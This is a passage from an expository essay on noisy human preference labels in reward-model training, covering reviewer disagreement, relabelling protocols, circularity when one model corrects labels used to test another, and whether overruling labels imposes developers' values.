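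Blind reviewers can also share a misunderstanding. *Cited but Unused* (2026) asked three people whether a chatbot's answer came from the passages it had received or from its own memory. Their majority contradicted the automatic label on 20 of 116 items, and 18 of those disagreements were in the same direction. People tended to attribute plainly false answers to the model's memory, even when the answer repeated a false passage. Disagreement this one-sided suggests that the reviewers' judgments and the automatic labels reflect different standards, and adding more reviewers would only confirm the majority's standard.

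Discussion can expose a misunderstanding of this kind. The reviewers for *DeepResearch RewardBench* agreed 63% of the time at first and about 85% after discussion. In the dataset that Gooding and Mansoor used, researchers at first agreed between 65% and 80% of the time, depending on the difficulty of the comparison, and about 95% after discussion. But higher agreement doesn't show whether people corrected mistakes or gave way to a confident colleague.

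Only the original chooser can say what they meant, for example how they understood "any others" in the dating conversation. Researchers rarely ask, and a changed answer doesn't prove that the first was a mistake. Suppose someone prefers B on 80% of occasions. Asked again, they will reverse an earlier choice of A 80% of the time, but an earlier choice of B only 20% of the time. A good reward model will predict B, so people will reverse labels that differ from its prediction more often than labels that match it, even if nobody made an error.

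A change of mind is evidence of a mistake only if something specific caused it. *RITE* (2026), a study of shopping agents, used a two-stage procedure that a developer could adapt. Annotators first judged each case blind, and the researchers locked these answers. The annotators then saw the automatic label with its reasons and could agree, disagree or say they were unsure. With preference labels, the blind stage would show how often people switch without seeing the label or its reasons, and the second stage would show how often a reason changes their mind. To separate the effect of information from social pressure, the developer could give half of the choosers the relevant fact, such as the correct date, and tell the others only that a model disagreed.

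Checking outcomes doesn't rely on anyone's opinion of the responses, but it is expensive and needs an agreed goal. The plan study cost $4,000 for 300 pairs, or about $13 per pair. Checking facts is cheaper. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026) used both an expert's judgement and a comparison with authoritative published sources to settle disputed labels in medical answers. Those two methods can also disagree, for example when guidelines are out of date.

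Results from Liu and colleagues, who made the Skywork-Reward-V2 models, suggest that checking is worth the effort. Annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses improved the training data enough to raise a reward model's average benchmark score from 71.0 to 71.4. The score reached 72.1 when annotators also had written criteria for each pair, and 74.2 when they could also use search engines, code execution and other tools. Several of the benchmarks test correctness, so the gain would probably be smaller on questions of taste.

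### Correcting labels with another model

Human review is slow, so many developers use a second preference model to flag labels as wrong. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) found that a reward model contradicted a noticeable share of labels in open datasets and cited this as support for filtering the data with reward models. The contradictions alone can't justify such filtering, because they would also appear if the reward model were wrong.

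Testing a reward model becomes circular when a similar model has corrected the labels. Suppose a reward model matches 70 of 100 labels, and 5 of the 30 it contradicts are real mistakes. Its accuracy against correct labels is 75%. If a second model with similar preferences flips 22 labels, 20 that the first model contradicts and 2 that it matches, the first model's score rises from 70% to 88%. Most of the gain comes from replacing people's genuine choices with a preference that the two models share.

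Using a different model for the corrections helps only if it makes different errors. *DeepResearch RewardBench* responds to concerns about circularity by noting that its two main labelling models aren't among those it evaluates and that people verified the labels. The human check matters more, since models from different companies can still favour the same style. In *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026), a second model agreed with all 40 of the decisions it reviewed, but the paper acknowledges that this is "not verification but a second model's agreement". Even if the second model were reliable, 40 agreements would still be consistent with an error rate of up to about 7%.

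*WorldPM* (2025) illustrates how much the choice of test can matter. Filtering preference data from the question-and-answer site Quora with a reward model raised accuracy on RewardBench from 69.0% to 85.4%, but raised accuracy on human votes only from 60.2% to 62.2%. Human votes include more close calls, which limits any gain. The filter may also have passed on preferences that reward models share and that raise scores on RewardBench. Filtering data from Stack Exchange changed accuracy by less than one percentage point on either test.

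Using models to correct labels can still be useful if some human evidence is kept out of the correction process. In the large automatic stage of their pipeline, Liu and colleagues kept a pair without further checks if their current reward model agreed with its label. Language models guided by human-labelled examples reviewed the rest. Another filter used a reward model trained only on labels that people had verified. Checking training data with models in this way could be circular, but the resulting reward models also became much better at predicting Arena visitors' votes, which the pipeline hadn't corrected. The experimental version, which added pairs with flipped labels, predicted those votes even better. Some of the flips must have brought the data closer to what people choose, although the extra training data may also have helped.

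Human input also mattered within the pipeline. In a smaller test, filtering by people raised the average benchmark score by 2.3 points, while filtering by language models alone raised it by 0.1.

### Whether overruling labels imposes the developer's values

A developer who can declare a choice mistaken can remove any preference they dislike. They might justify this as improving data quality, describing a taste for blunt answers as carelessness or a political opinion as misinformation, but the chatbot would then reflect the developer's values. Balepur and colleagues acknowledge a mild form of this danger, writing that optimising only for helpfulness risks a paternalistic "eat your veggies" effect and that what users like still matters. The mnemonic study kept students' stated preferences in its training signal because students could reasonably not want a bizarre or offensive memory aid, even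 if it worked well.

The objection is a good reason to limit the reasons for which developers can overrule labels, but leaving labels alone isn't neutral. A developer has already influenced them by choosing the annotators, wording the question, leaving out a "both are bad" button and recording only the majority choice when annotators disagree. Never correcting labels also favours whoever is best at producing attractive but unhelpful responses.

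Whether changing a label corrects an error depends largely on whose standard is used. If the chooser withdraws a choice after learning that a date was wrong, the developer has applied the chooser's own standard. The plan study comes close to this, because participants wanted to answer quickly and accurately, and the researchers measured both. A developer who flips votes for unsafe answers from people who meant them, as in the Arena experiment described earlier, is applying a different standard. There may be a good reason to do so, since a chatbot's answer can harm people other than the user. But the voters didn't make a mistake about their own preferences, and calling the change an error correction hides a policy decision that others might want to dispute.

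Developers can make corrections to human labels visible by keeping each original label next to the corrected one and recording who changed it and why. They could then report a reward model's accuracy against both sets of labels, and anyone who disagrees with a reason for changing labels could restore the originals it affected.
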